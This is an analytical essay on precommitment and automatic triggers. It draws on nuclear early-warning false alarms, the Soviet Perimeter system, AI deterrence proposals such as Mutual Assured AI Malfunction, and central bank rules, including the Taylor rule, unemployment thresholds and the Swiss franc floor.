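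In June 1980 a faulty computer chip caused NORAD's equipment to send out false counts of incoming missiles. This time the error was easier to catch, because officers at other command centers, such as the Strategic Air Command in Nebraska, had two sets of displays. One showed NORAD's analysis of all the sensor data, and the other showed data directly from the satellites and some of the radars (Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, 2023). A fault in NORAD's messages would not affect the direct data, so the officers could check the messages against it.

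The best-known case happened on the night of 26 September 1983 at the Soviet center operating the early-warning satellites. A computer showed one missile launched from the United States and, a few minutes later, several more. Podvig writes that the alarm apparently went up the whole chain to the General Staff automatically. The crew found nothing wrong with the equipment or software, but the satellite's visual image showed no launch. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, reported that he judged the alarm false. He knew that the system was new and that false alarms happened. He also thought a surprise attack unlikely and didn't believe the United States would begin a war with only a few missiles. An investigation reportedly found that the software had misread the satellite's signal in difficult lighting.

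Podvig thinks the usual account, that Petrov prevented a nuclear war, exaggerates the danger. He finds no evidence that the General Staff was thinking of acting on the alarm, and says it could at most have led to the preliminary command. That seems right if the procedure worked as he describes, but if Blair's view of Soviet policy is correct, Petrov's judgment mattered more.

Accounts of the last alarm differ on what happened. On 25 January 1995 a Russian radar detected a large scientific rocket fired from northern Norway. Norway had announced the launch, but the notice probably never reached the radar's operators. The Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Command and Control* says that the alert activated the "nuclear footballs" of President Boris Yeltsin, the defense minister and the chief of the General Staff, and that the three men watched the rocket's flight on their terminals.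 In this version the crisis ended after about eight minutes, perhaps two minutes before the deadline, as the rocket flew away from Russia. Podvig doubts that the terminals were ever activated. No disinterested and knowledgeable source has confirmed that they were, and some evidence suggests that officials demonstrated the terminal to Yeltsin the next day. Podvig adds that the leaders did not issue the preliminary command in any account.

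In January 1978 the commander of a Soviet radar site in the Far East ran a simulated Chinese attack to impress a visiting party official and forgot or did not bother to tell his superiors. The army's command center called off the resulting alarm about seven minutes before the supposed impact. In the mid-1970s a technical fault sent about thirty Soviet missile command centers an automatic order to go on combat alert. Only one obeyed, because the others recognized the mistake.

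Podvig counts this distrust as a protection, since operators who knew the systems were unreliable tended to read odd signals as malfunctions. But it is an awkward basis for an automatic commitment, because officers who have learned to discount alarms may also discount a real one. The better protection was a source of evidence that did not share the fault, such as the radar stations in 1979 or the satellite picture in 1983, and enough time to examine it.

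### How Perimeter worked

Leaders who plan to wait for nuclear explosions before retaliating have to worry that the first ones will kill them. American presidents responded by giving some generals and admirals conditional authority to launch. Soviet leaders disliked delegating that power, Blair writes. They dug deep command bunkers and built Perimeter, a system also known as Dead Hand.

Blair (1993) described the system in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, drawing on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated it. In a crisis the General Staff would send a special radio station a message that contained part of the codes for unlocking the missiles and allowed the station to act alone. Devices at the station would watch for nearby nuclear explosions and a break in communications with the General Staff. If they detected both, the station would assemble a launch order and send it through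 a buried antenna to rocket sites as far as 600 miles away. Rockets there would record the order, launch themselves and fly over the Soviet missile fields for about 30 minutes, broadcasting the order directly to the missiles below. In Blair's account a small team carried out some mechanical procedures and machines did everything else.

The Soviets tested Perimeter on 13 November 1984. A station near Moscow sent the launch order to a rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site. The rocket flew within radio range of Kazakhstan and relayed the order to a long-range missile there, which then launched. American intelligence tracked both launches, which were 40 minutes apart and looked like an ordinary test.

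Podvig's account gives people a larger role. In it, the preliminary command authorizes a reserve command post to launch if its crew confirms nuclear explosions and the loss of both the leadership and the central command post. He says outsiders don't know how much freedom the crew had. Soviet documents show that officials discussed a fully automatic mode in the 1980s, but the idea lacked support among the leaders and the system never operated that way. A 2009 commentary from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation likewise describes authority passing to one man in a hidden bunker. The United States also had rockets for broadcasting launch orders, but someone had to decide to use them, according to The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn’t Have An Automatic “Dead Hand” Trigger*.

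Requiring two conditions should prevent many false alarms. Neither a broken cable nor an earthquake that resembles an explosion can cause a launch by itself. But one accidental nuclear explosion in Moscow might meet both conditions. Podvig reports that Soviet leaders might have chosen not to retaliate for a single explosion, assuming it was an accident. Perimeter would take over when those leaders were dead or out of reach, and a machine, or a few officers in a bunker, might retaliate anyway. RAND, an American research institute, lists Dead Hand falsely indicating an attack as one of three main paths to an accidental nuclear war.

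### Whether Perimeter let leaders wait

The journalist Nicholas Thompson argued in *Wired* in 2009 that Perimeter was a safety device, meant to keep an overeager Soviet leader "from launching prematurely during a crisis" (quoted in Smith, *The Dead Hand*, 2009). One of his main sources was Valery Yarynich, a former colonel in the Soviet rocket forces. A leader who sees a doubtful warning may fear that if he waits and the attack is real, nobody will be left to retaliate. With Perimeter switched on, he can wait, because retaliation will follow without him if the attack is real and nothing will happen if the warning is false.

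Perimeter is the clearest Cold War case of an automatic response meant to relieve pressure on the person who would otherwise have to choose. That purpose fits the procedure Podvig describes, in which a preliminary command prepared the missiles and authorized the reserve post, and the leaders were then supposed to wait for proof of an attack.

There is less evidence that Perimeter made Soviet leaders more willing to wait. Blair's informants, some of them designers, told him it was simply meant to stop a sudden strike from paralyzing the Soviet arsenal. That is compatible with Thompson's version, but it suggests that calming the leaders may have been a side benefit or an attractive later explanation. Hardened silos, backup command posts and missiles expected to survive also gave leaders reason to wait. Podvig knows of no false alarm that led to the preliminary command, so there is no recorded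 case of a Soviet leader holding fire because Perimeter was on. If Blair is right that the Soviets adopted launch on warning anyway, they did not trust Perimeter enough to give up the hastier option.

On this argument, the important factor seems to have been confidence that a response would still be possible later. In *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch*, Podvig (2006) makes the related argument that cutting the missiles on high alert to about 500 warheads on each side would not reduce the risk of an accidental launch, because it would do little to change Russian forces' vulnerability to a first strike.

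Perimeter could also have deterred the United States from trying to destroy the Soviet leadership in one strike, but only if American planners knew that the missiles would be launched anyway. Secrecy removed much of this benefit. Soviet officials understood the problem, and the automatic mode they discussed would have included notifying the adversary that it was on. But they never adopted that mode, and Podvig writes that the Soviet Union did not try to explain its command procedures to the United States. He doubts that Washington would have believed an explanation, since it had treated the Soviet promise of 1982 not to use nuclear weapons first with considerable skepticism.

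Experts began publishing articles about Perimeter in the early 1990s. When Thompson later described it to James Woolsey, a former CIA director, Woolsey replied, "I hope to God the Soviets were more sensible than that," according to ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*. His reaction suggests that the system had done little to deter Americans. It could still have the effect Thompson describes while it was secret, because only the Soviet leaders had to know about it for it to make them more patient. Commitments meant to steady the people who make them can therefore work in secret, unlike those meant to frighten a rival.

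### Threatening to sabotage AI projects

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang apply the idea of deterrence to AI. They expect that a state which sees a rival about to gain lasting dominance through AI will sabotage the rival's project, by cyberattack or, if necessary, by attacking its data centers. If every state knows this, none should try to gain such dominance. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

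Critics object that nobody knows what the trigger for the threat is. A missile launch is a definite event that gives off heat, yet in 1983 a Soviet computer reported several launches that had not happened. There is no comparable sign that an AI project is about to make a country dominant. Much of the progress is in software and ideas that outsiders cannot see, and states may misjudge what they do see. *Demonstrating Restraint* cites research showing that Chinese military analysts treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, which built the Go-playing program AlphaGo, as an extension of American state power. The paper also points out that it would be hard to prove a country had no secret data centers. A missed trigger would defeat the purpose of the threat, and a false alarm could lead to an attack on a nuclear-armed country.

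Hendrycks and his coauthors answer that governments should spell out how they would escalate and use inspections to help distinguish destabilizing projects from acceptable ones. That would make the trigger clearer if rivals could agree on where to draw the line and how to inspect, which would be hard. In a later defense of deterrence, Hendrycks and Khoja argued that "states cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI against them" (ASI is artificial superintelligence). This is a reason to want some form of deterrence, but it doesn't help anyone decide when to attack.

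The Soviet method of waiting for proof may not work for AI either. If AI could give one country lasting dominance, proof might arrive too late to respond. But *Demonstrating Restraint* notes that such dominance may be impossible, because a country would have to reduce the expected damage from retaliation below a disastrous level. A government confident that its nuclear forces would survive a rival's AI would have much less reason to act on an uncertain warning.

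*Demonstrating Restraint* itself explores a different approach, in which the United States would try to convince its adversaries that it would not use an AI advantage to destroy them. A simple model in the paper explains why promises may not be enough. Country A is about to gain a decisive advantage, and country B has to decide whether to attack first. An attack costs each side c. If B waits and A exploits its advantage, B loses more than c, while A gains V if it is aggressive and nothing if it is not. Suppose A promises restraint and will pay a penalty m if it breaks the promise. An aggressive A then compares V − m with zero, so it keeps the promise only if

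m ≥ V.

Spending the money at the start does not help. If A pays m whatever it does later, an aggressive A gets V − m by exploiting its advantage and −m by holding back. The difference is V however large m is, and an aggressive A would pay to look peaceful and avoid the attack. So only a penalty that depends on A's later conduct can change that conduct, and it must be at least as large as the prize V, which might be enormous here. A's leaders may also change, or their aims may change once they have power.

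The paper therefore considers penalties that would be harder to escape. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely, so that the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its word. More drastically, a mechanism could cut the power to important military data centers as soon as it detected an American first strike. The nearest precedent in the paper is the "snapback" in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. Once a party reported a serious violation, United Nations sanctions would return automatically unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted.

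A mechanism of this kind would need the same protection against false alarms as a missile warning system. Adversaries would also try to trigger it falsely, and one could fake the signs of an American strike so that the United States disabled its own data centers. Letting a person or body stop the penalty would guard against this, but it might also let a dominant United States escape punishment. The paper leaves that choice open and describes American agreement to such a mechanism today as very unlikely.

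## Central bank interest-rate rules and published thresholds

Central banks also bind themselves in advance, but they can correct a mistake far more easily than a government facing a missile warning. The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets interest rates for the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, meets eight times a year and can change a rate it thinks was wrong at the next meeting. Pressure on its members also builds more slowly. Higher rates restrain inflation but reduce employment, so politicians facing an election tend to prefer low rates, as do governments with large debts. The theory of time inconsistency gave central bankers a reason to want a rule, and in 1993 the economist John Taylor published one simple enough to calculate by hand.

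### The Taylor rule

Taylor (1993), in *Discretion versus policy rules in practice*, proposed a formula for the federal funds rate, the overnight rate between American banks that the FOMC controls:

r = p + 0.5y + 0.5(p − 2) + 2

Here r is the interest rate, p is inflation over the previous four quarters, and y is the output gap, the percentage by which output is above or below its trend. The 2 in brackets is the inflation target. The last 2 is the inflation-adjusted interest rate that suits an economy with inflation on target and output on trend. For such an economy, the formula gives an interest rate of 4 percent.

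If inflation is 4 percent and output is 1 percent above trend, the rate should be 4 + 0.5 + 1 + 2 = 7.5 percent. If inflation rises to 5 percent, the rate should be 9 percent, so each extra point of inflation adds 1.5 points to the rate. If the rate rose by less than inflation, borrowing would become cheaper in real terms while inflation was rising.

Because the formula has no tripwire, its response changes smoothly with the measurements, and a small measurement error produces a small policy error. Near a tripwire, the same error can set off the whole response or prevent it. But measurement errors can also be large. Nobody can observe the output gap directly, because it depends on an estimate of the trend. If the FOMC believes the gap is 1 when it is really −1, it will set the rate at 7.5 percent instead of the 6.5 percent that the formula gives for the true gap.

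Taylor chose round numbers for his formula to represent the findings of a larger research project that had compared rules in nine economic models. In those models, rules that responded to prices and output did better than rules that targeted the money supply or an exchange rate (which Switzerland's central bank later targeted). The formula matched the actual federal funds rate from 1987 to 1992 surprisingly well. The main exception was in 1987, when the FOMC cut rates after the stock market crashed.

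Taylor approved of that exception and did not want officials to apply the formula mechanically. His other example was the oil shock of 1990. After Iraq invaded Kuwait, the average monthly oil price rose from $17 a barrel in July to $36 in October. The formula implied higher interest rates, because in the short run prices would rise by more than output would fall. Taylor thought raising rates would be a mistake if the oil price rise was temporary, and futures prices suggested it was. The price for immediate delivery had risen by $25, but the price for delivery in December 1991 had risen by only about $4.

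He suggested that the Federal Reserve's staff include the formula's result in the briefing papers for each meeting, or that the committee adopt the general principles without the numbers. Either way, officials would keep to the same approach for at least several years, since a rule they constantly revised would earn them no credibility. They would still have a good deal of discretion, but would no longer start from scratch at every meeting.

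### The rule with the data of the day

Taylor tested his formula on revised figures, but officials setting a rate have only early estimates of past output and prices, and must rely on forecasts for the current quarter. In *Monetary Policy Rules Based on Real-Time Data*, Orphanides (2001) applied the formula to the information available at each date and found that the prescribed rates differed considerably from those based on revised data.

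Orphanides (1997) set out the calculation in an earlier version of the paper, using the forecasts that Federal Reserve staff prepared for the FOMC each February, May, August and November from 1987 to 1992. On average, the staff estimated that output was 1.25 percent below potential, but the figures as revised by late 1994 put it only 0.23 percent below. The rates that the formula prescribed with the early and revised data differed by almost two percentage points at most. The standard deviation of the difference was 0.58 percentage points, slightly more than that of the quarterly change in the federal funds rate. Guessing that the rate would stay where it was last quarter would therefore have been more accurate than applying the formula to the early data.

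Data revisions could reverse the judgment of whether the FOMC had been too lenient. On the figures available in 1992, its rate that year was above the one the formula prescribed, because the recovery looked much weaker than it did after revision. On the revised figures available by 1994, the FOMC seemed to have kept the rate below the formula, and some observers praised it for responding to financial strains that the formula ignored. Waiting a few months to audit compliance would not have solved the problem, since the prescription for a given quarter could still change substantially a year later.

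Orphanides also found that a formula using the staff's forecasts for three or four quarters ahead described the FOMC's decisions better than Taylor's did. Looking ahead makes sense because interest rates take time to affect the economy. But forecasts involve judgment, so using them in a rule gives the forecasters influence over the rate it prescribes. This might shift some pressure from the committee to the forecasters.

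### Results when policy stayed near the rule

Nikolsko-Rzhevskyy, Papell and Prodan (2014), in *Deviations from rules-based policy and their effects*, measured how far the actual interest rate was from three versions of the Taylor rule. They used a statistical test to divide the years into periods of small and large deviations, so that hindsight could not influence the dates. Under the original version, policy stayed close to the rule until 1974 and from 1985 to 2000, and deviated from it in 1974–85 and 2001–13. Economic loss, calculated from inflation and unemployment, was lower in the periods close to the rule on every measure they tried. Teryoshin (2023), in *Historical Performance of Rule-Like Monetary Policy*, found a similar association across nine countries, mainly because inflation was steadier.

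These results do not show that following the rule caused the better outcomes. Oil shocks and banking crises damage an economy and also give officials good reasons to deviate from the rule, so bad years and large deviations would tend to coincide even if every deviation helped. Cochrane, Taylor and Wieland (2019), who favor rules, acknowledge that economists often defend particular deviations this way and that rules are hard to tell from discretion in practice.

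The inflation of the 1970s should be the best evidence for the rule, but researchers disagree about whether the FOMC departed from it. Nikolsko-Rzhevskyy and his colleagues found that from 1974 the FOMC kept rates well below the rule for years while inflation soared. But Orphanides (2000), in *Activist Stabilization Policy and Inflation*, calculated that, with the figures the Commerce Department was publishing at the time, the rule would have prescribed roughly the policy the FOMC followed. If so, following the rule would not have prevented the inflation. The disagreement seems to come largely from how they estimated the output gap. Nikolsko-Rzhevskyy and his colleagues fitted their own trend to the data available at the time, using a straight line until 1973 and a curve afterward. Officials in 1974 could not have known to switch methods, so Orphanides's calculation is probably the better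 guide to how the rule would have worked in practice.

### The attempt to write the rule into law

On 19 November 2015 the House of Representatives passed the Fed Oversight Reform and Modernization (FORM) Act, which never became law. The House Rules Committee's *Text of H.R. 3189, FORM Act of 2015* (2015) would have required the FOMC to send Congress a formula for its interest rate within 48 hours of each meeting and explain any difference from the Taylor rule. An escape clause would have let the FOMC set the formula aside because of "changing market conditions" if it sent an explanation and an updated formula within 48 hours. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, would have judged whether the FOMC had complied. If it had not, congressional committees could have summoned the chair to testify and ordered an audit of monetary policy.

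Janet Yellen, then the Federal Reserve's chair, called the bill "a grave mistake". In a letter to the leaders of the House, Yellen (2015) wrote that economists did not agree on any one simple rule and that no such rule dealt adequately with interest rates near zero. She cited a study in which Federal Reserve economists estimated that, if the FOMC had followed the Taylor rule since the financial crisis, unemployment would still have been above 6 percent in late 2015 and inflation would have been somewhat below zero. She also feared that reviews by the GAO would bring short-term political pressure into the committee's meetings.

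Supporters of the bill replied that it did not bind the Federal Reserve to any rule. In *Statement on Policy Rules Legislation*, Hansen, Lucas, Prescott and colleagues (2016), including Taylor and Orphanides, pointed out that the FOMC would choose its own strategy and could depart from it if it explained why. They argued that a published strategy "helps prevent policy makers from bending under pressure".

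Yellen's unemployment figures are evidence against following the rule strictly, but the bill did not require that. Her concern about pressure is harder to dismiss. An official who departed from the formula during a crisis would have had two days to write a justification and might have had to defend it before a hostile committee soon afterward. Departures would not have been rare, so this would have been more than a modest burden.

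In *Policy Rule Legislation in Practice*, Nikolsko-Rzhevskyy, Papell and Prodan (2016) checked when the actual interest rate was more than two percentage points away from versions of the rule that Federal Reserve officials had recommended. For the years after 2008, they used an estimated "shadow" rate, which can fall below zero.

| Version of the rule | Official who favored it | Deviations above 2 points, 1991–2015 |
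|---|---|---|
| Original, all consumer prices | none | 2001, 2003–04, 2008–09, 2011–15 |
| Original, without food and energy prices | Donald Kohn, 2007 | 2001–02, 2011–15 |
| Original, a different price index without food and energy | Ben Bernanke, 2010 | most of 2012–15 |
| Double weight on the output gap | Janet Yellen, 2012 | 1992, 2000–04, 2008–10, late 2014 to early 2015 |
| Original, with an equilibrium rate that varies over time | Janet Yellen, 2015 | 2003–05, 2008–09, late 2014 |

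Every version of the rule had long periods of large deviations. Taylor had criticized the low rates of 2003–05, but the large deviations in those years disappear with Kohn's or Bernanke's measure of inflation. Both men had respectable reasons for their choice, but a committee that can pick its own measure will often find one that justifies what it has already done. Nikolsko-Rzhevskyy and his colleagues supported the legislation anyway because they thought it would make policy more predictable. They also noted that if the Federal Reserve changed its rule too often, it would invite the charge that it had no rule.

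### The Federal Reserve's 6.5 percent threshold

By December 2012 the federal funds rate had been near zero for four years, and the FOMC could hardly cut it further. It could still lower long-term rates by convincing investors that the short-term rate would stay low, a technique called forward guidance. Investors had reason to doubt such a promise, since the committee might prefer higher rates once the economy recovered. The FOMC had been saying that it did not expect to raise rates before a given date, most recently mid-2015. It now replaced the date with conditions that anyone could check.

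The Federal Reserve (2012) announced that it would probably keep the federal funds rate near zero at least as long as unemployment stayed above 6.5 percent, projected inflation one to two years ahead was no higher than 2.5 percent, and long-term inflation expectations remained stable. It added that it would also consider other information. Jeffrey Lacker, a member of its rate-setting committee, voted against the decision, partly because he opposed stating the conditions this way.

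Bernanke repeatedly called these numbers "thresholds, not triggers", as the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chairman Bernanke's Press Conference* (2013) records. When unemployment reached 6.5 percent, the FOMC would review whether the wider economy justified raising rates, whereas a trigger would have forced it to raise them. The promise therefore discouraged an early increase but left the committee as free as before once unemployment had fallen far enough. An AI company could likewise treat a test score as a trigger, by promising to stop training when a model reaches it, or as a threshold, by promising only to call a meeting.

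The conditions were meant to calm investors by letting them work out what bad news meant for interest rates. If the economy weakened, investors would expect the FOMC to wait longer to raise rates, and would push long-term rates down without any new announcement. Bernanke called this an "automatic stabilizer", according to Treasury & Risk (2012). A fixed date, by contrast, becomes outdated whenever the forecast changes, and the committee then has to decide in public whether to move it.

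It is hard to tell how well the thresholds worked. The Federal Reserve told Congress in February 2013 that financial conditions had eased during the second half of 2012, partly because of its actions, but the thresholds were in place for less than three weeks of that period. In the summer of 2013, long-term rates rose by about a percentage point after Bernanke said that the Federal Reserve might soon slow its bond purchases. A separate, vaguer condition governed those purchases, which were to continue until the outlook for jobs had improved "substantially". In June Bernanke tried to make this condition more precise by saying that unemployment would probably be about 7 percent when the purchases ended. Unemployment reached 7 percent in November, when the Federal Reserve was still buying $85 billion of bonds a month.

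Unemployment also fell toward 6.5 percent faster than officials had expected, partly because discouraged people had stopped looking for work and no longer counted as unemployed. In December 2013 the FOMC said it would probably keep interest rates near zero "well past" the threshold. When a reporter asked why he did not just name a lower number, Bernanke replied that unemployment was probably the best single indicator, so the threshold was a reasonable point at which to start considering others. The committee would then examine hiring, resignations, vacancies, wages and long-term unemployment, which no single figure could summarize.

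In March 2014, with unemployment at 6.7 percent, the FOMC dropped its unemployment threshold. It would now consider a wide range of information and expected to keep the rate near zero for a "considerable time" after the bond purchases ended. It said its intentions had not changed. Narayana Kocherlakota dissented because he thought the new wording weakened the committee's commitment to bring inflation back up to 2 percent and created uncertainty. That afternoon a reporter asked Yellen, who had just succeeded Bernanke, how long a "considerable time" was. She suggested about six months. Investors seized on that figure, which the committee had never agreed on, and share prices fell.

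The FOMC kept its literal promise, since unemployment was 5 percent when it first raised the rate in December 2015. People who had relied on the threshold as a minimum were right to do so, but those who had used it to predict when rates would rise were wrong by more than a year and a half. The loss of credibility was therefore probably small, and it came mostly from investors treating the threshold as a trigger despite Bernanke's warnings.

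Some advocates of low rates wanted the Federal Reserve to improve the threshold instead of abandoning it. In 2020 Amarnath and Joshi, of the research and advocacy group Employ America, proposed six changes, including a preference for measures of how fully the economy was using its available workers. Such measures might have accounted for people who had given up looking for work, but they would not have settled what the committee should do once the threshold was crossed.

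### The Bank of England's 7 percent threshold

Mark Carney became governor of the Bank of England in July 2013, and the following month the Bank adopted a similar condition. It did not intend to raise its interest rate from 0.5 percent at least until unemployment, then 7.8 percent, had fallen to 7 percent. It attached three "knockouts", escape clauses under which the promise would lapse early:

1. The Bank's interest-rate committee thought that inflation 18 to 24 months ahead was more likely than not to be at least half a point above its 2 percent target.
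2. People's expectations of inflation over the medium term were no longer firmly anchored.
3. The Bank's separate committee for financial stability judged that low rates posed a significant threat that regulators could not contain by other means.

The Bank's own committees would decide whether each knockout had occurred, so the knockouts limited the promise but gave outsiders little to check. The unemployment threshold was the firmest part of the arrangement because the figure came from the national statistics office, but it was the part that failed. The Bank expected unemployment to take about three years to reach 7 percent, but it fell to 7.1 percent in the three months to November 2013.

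Employers were hiring quickly while output per worker stayed weak. The Bank had assumed that productivity would recover along with the economy, so that firms could produce more without hiring many more people. Unemployment turned out to be a poor measure of how much the economy could grow before inflation rose, which was what the Bank cared about. In February 2014, before unemployment had reached the threshold or any of the knockouts had taken effect, the Bank replaced the threshold with a broader assessment of spare capacity and a promise that any rate increases would be gradual and limited.

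Carney maintained that the guidance had worked because businesses understood that the Bank would not raise rates at the first sign of recovery. His claim has some support, since rates stayed where they were and unemployment kept falling. Bond investors were less convinced, and British long-term rates rose in the weeks after the August announcement, although rising American rates may have pulled them up. Each surprising unemployment figure revived speculation about an early increase, so the threshold did not spare the Bank from explaining itself every month, as a threshold should. Within six months, the Bank had to design new guidance.

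After the Bank replaced the threshold, its hints about rates shifted. In June 2014 Carney said that rates might rise sooner than markets expected. Twelve days later he sounded more cautious, and a member of Parliament compared the Bank to an "unreliable boyfriend". The Bank did not raise rates until November 2017. Carney probably lost some trust when the threshold failed, but the shifting hints seem to have done more damage, and a central bank can give those without publishing a threshold.

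### The Federal Reserve's conditions of September 2020

With interest rates near zero again during the COVID-19 pandemic, the FOMC adopted a new strategy in August 2020. Inflation had usually been below 2 percent in the previous decade, so the committee would now aim for an average of 2 percent, allowing inflation to run moderately higher after a period below target. It would also respond when employment fell short of its maximum, but no longer treat high employment as a problem in itself. In September it applied this strategy to interest rates. According to *Policy Rule Forward Guidance Following the Covid-19 Recession* (Papell and Prodan, 2020), the rate would stay near zero until the economy reached maximum employment and inflation had risen to 2 percent and was on track to exceed it moderately for some time.

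The 2020 promise lasted until all of its conditions had been met, so any one unmet condition could prolong it. Under the 2012 promise, a fall in unemployment or a rise in projected inflation was enough to open a review, because the promise lasted only while every condition held. The FOMC also set no number for "maximum employment" in 2020 and would itself decide when the economy had reached it.

Unemployment fell below 6.5 percent in January 2021, so the old threshold would have triggered a review almost immediately. Consumer price inflation reached 5 percent in May and 7 percent in December. That month the FOMC acknowledged that inflation had been above 2 percent for some time, but it still expected to wait for maximum employment before raising rates. It first raised the rate in March 2022 and then had to hurry, raising it by three-quarters of a point at four meetings in a row.

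*The Inflation Surge of the 2020s* (Eggertsson and Kohn, 2023) examined how far the new strategy, the guidance and the bond purchases had delayed the response. Kohn, a former Federal Reserve vice chair, had defended the low rates of 2003–05, but this time he and Eggertsson concluded that the strategy and the guidance had contributed to the surge. In their view, the FOMC had designed its strategy for the low inflation of the previous two decades and had given it a bias toward higher inflation that did not suit the 2020s, which would make the strategy brittle.

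Papell and Prodan (2022), in *Policy Rules and Forward Guidance Following the Covid-19 Recession*, blamed the September guidance more than the August strategy. They argued that the FOMC fell behind because it followed the guidance instead of a policy rule, even one consistent with the new strategy. In June 2022 they also calculated that a policy rule would have produced a smoother path of rate increases from then on than the committee planned. If they are right, the FOMC could have kept its new aims and avoided most of the delay by leaving itself free to respond earlier.

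One reply is that interest rates were not the main cause of the inflation. Bernanke and Blanchard (2023) attributed most of it to sharp rises in commodity prices and to shortages in particular industries, and found that tight labor markets were not the main cause. Inflation also soared in Britain and the euro area, where central banks had not made the same promises. This is a good answer to the claim that the guidance caused the whole surge, but Eggertsson and Kohn claim only that it contributed. Bernanke and Blanchard also found that overheated labor markets have more persistent effects on wages and prices, which suggests that waiting for maximum employment was risky.

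Another reply is that officials misjudged the inflation and would have waited even without the guidance. In September 2021 the typical FOMC member expected inflation of only 2.2 percent in 2022, but it was more than 5 percent. The Taylor rule would have called for much higher rates in 2021, but officials believed that the rise in prices was temporary. Taylor himself had rightly advised officials to look past a temporary rise in 1990, but doing so in 2021 was a mistake.

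The forecasting error probably explains more of the delay than the guidance does, but the guidance made the error more damaging. The FOMC could not have raised the rate slightly as a precaution in the autumn of 2021 without first explaining why it was abandoning its published conditions. The guidance kept decisions calm for about a year by making an increase hard to propose, and the committee then had to make its largest decisions in a hurry.

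The Federal Reserve finished a review of its strategy in August 2025. It dropped the plan to offset low inflation with a later overshoot and returned to aiming simply for 2 percent. It removed the wording about shortfalls of employment, though it still said employment could sometimes exceed estimates of its maximum without endangering stable prices. It also stopped treating near-zero rates as a defining feature of the economy. Jerome Powell, then the chair, said the idea of a deliberate, moderate overshoot had proved irrelevant. The revised strategy contains no formula or numerical threshold for raising rates.

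Trust in the inflation target survived after the FOMC abandoned its 2020 approach. Surveys and bond prices suggested that even when inflation was at its highest, most people still expected it to return to about 2 percent in the long run. The loss of credibility may appear only in the next deep recession, if the FOMC again promises to keep rates low well into the recovery and investors remember how the last such promise ended.

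## The Swiss National Bank's exchange-rate limit, 2011 to 2015

Central bankers who had published unemployment thresholds for interest rates still had to decide what to do when unemployment reached one. The Swiss National Bank (SNB) left itself much less to decide. On 6 September 2011 it promised to buy unlimited euros at 1.20 Swiss francs each whenever the price fell to that level. It kept the promise for more than three years, then withdrew it without warning on 15 January 2015.

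### How the bank held the limit

Investors buy francs when they fear for other currencies, and from 2007 the banking crisis and then the euro area's debt crisis gave them reason to. In *After the minimum exchange rate* (2015), Fritz Zurbrügg, a member of the Swiss National Bank's three-member governing board, put the franc's inflation-adjusted value in August 2011 at 40 percent above its long-term average. Swiss exporters were struggling, and cheap imports threatened to start a general fall in prices. The bank had already cut its interest rate almost to zero. When it announced the limit, the franc immediately fell about 8 percent, according to Reuters' *SNB draws line in the sand to weaken franc* (2011).

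To stop the franc from rising, the SNB had to sell francs for euros, and it could create as many francs as it needed. It could therefore promise to buy euros without limit, although it would bear the loss if the euros it held fell in value. A central bank that wants to stop its currency from falling has to sell foreign reserves, which can run out.

Thomas Jordan, then the bank's vice-chairman, explained the arrangements at a briefing for news agencies (*Discussions on the topic of the euro/Swiss franc minimum exchange rate*, Jordan, 2012). He said the bank kept a standing offer on the electronic trading systems and watched the market continuously from Sunday evening, when Asia opened, until New York closed on Friday. More than 100 banks could sell euros to it directly, up to some hundreds of billions a day. Jordan had called the briefing because a few trades had gone through below 1.20 the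 previous Thursday, between banks that had no trading agreement with the SNB. The trades below the limit lasted only seconds, but the bank thought it should publicly confirm that its commitment still held.

Nobody had to interpret this trigger, because everyone in the market could see the price. But the euro's price was only an indirect measure of the danger, which was a franc too expensive for the Swiss economy. The measure was reliable in 2011, because the franc was rising against every major currency, but it was no longer reliable by 2014.

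### What doubt cost

Jermann (2016), in *Financial Markets' Views about the Euro-Swiss Franc Floor*, points out that a promise of this kind becomes expensive when people doubt it, because the bank has to absorb the money that comes in. In Jermann's model, the value of a euro today is an average of its future values if the limit survives and if the bank drops the limit, weighted by the probability of each.

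Suppose that a euro would be worth 1.00 franc without the limit, roughly Jermann's estimate for the spring of 2012. Suppose also that traders expect it to be worth 1.21 on average in three months if the limit survives. If q is the probability that the bank drops the limit in that time, and interest is negligible, the expected value of a euro is

1.21(1 − q) + 1.00q = 1.21 − 0.21q.

The expected value equals 1.20 when q is just under 5 percent. If q is lower, traders do better to keep their euros, and the bank need not buy any. If q is 25 percent, the expected value is about 1.16, so anyone who sells a euro to the bank for 1.20 gains about four centimes on average. The seller also risks very little, because if the limit holds, buying the euro back will cost only slightly more than 1.20.

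Doubt matters less when the limit is close to the price the market would set anyway. If a euro would be worth 1.18 francs without the limit, traders would still keep their euros even if q were 30 percent.

Jermann estimated the probabilities from the prices of options that paid out if the euro fell below 1.20 francs. These options would have been worthless if everyone had trusted the bank completely. The probabilities aren't pure forecasts, because nervous investors overpay for protection. The table lists them with the bank's purchases, which come from Central Banking's *SNB spent $19.6 billion maintaining minimum exchange rate* for 2011, Zurbrügg for 2012 and a report on MarketPulse for the later years.

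| Year | Foreign currency bought, billions of francs | Estimated chance that the limit would survive another three months |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 17.8 | often below 75% |
| 2012 | 188 | about 90% in mid-year, about 75% later |
| 2013 | 0 | rising |
| 2014 | 25.8 | 95% in August, about 80% at the end |
| 2015 | 86.1, mostly in January | about 80% until the removal |

The year 2013 fits the theory best. Traders increasingly believed the promise, the euro would have been worth about 1.20 francs even without the limit, and the bank bought nothing. The bank bought most heavily in 2012, although belief was fairly strong, because the euro crisis had pushed the value the euro would have had without the limit so far below 1.20 francs that even modest doubt made selling euros attractive. Jermann thinks the purchases strengthened belief, so buying in 2012 may have helped the bank avoid buying in 2013.

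The bank's foreign currency reserves rose in the same uneven way. They were 50.5 billion francs in 2007 and about 220 billion in August 2011, just before the promise. By the end of 2012 they had reached 432 billion. In November 2014 they were only about 30 billion higher.

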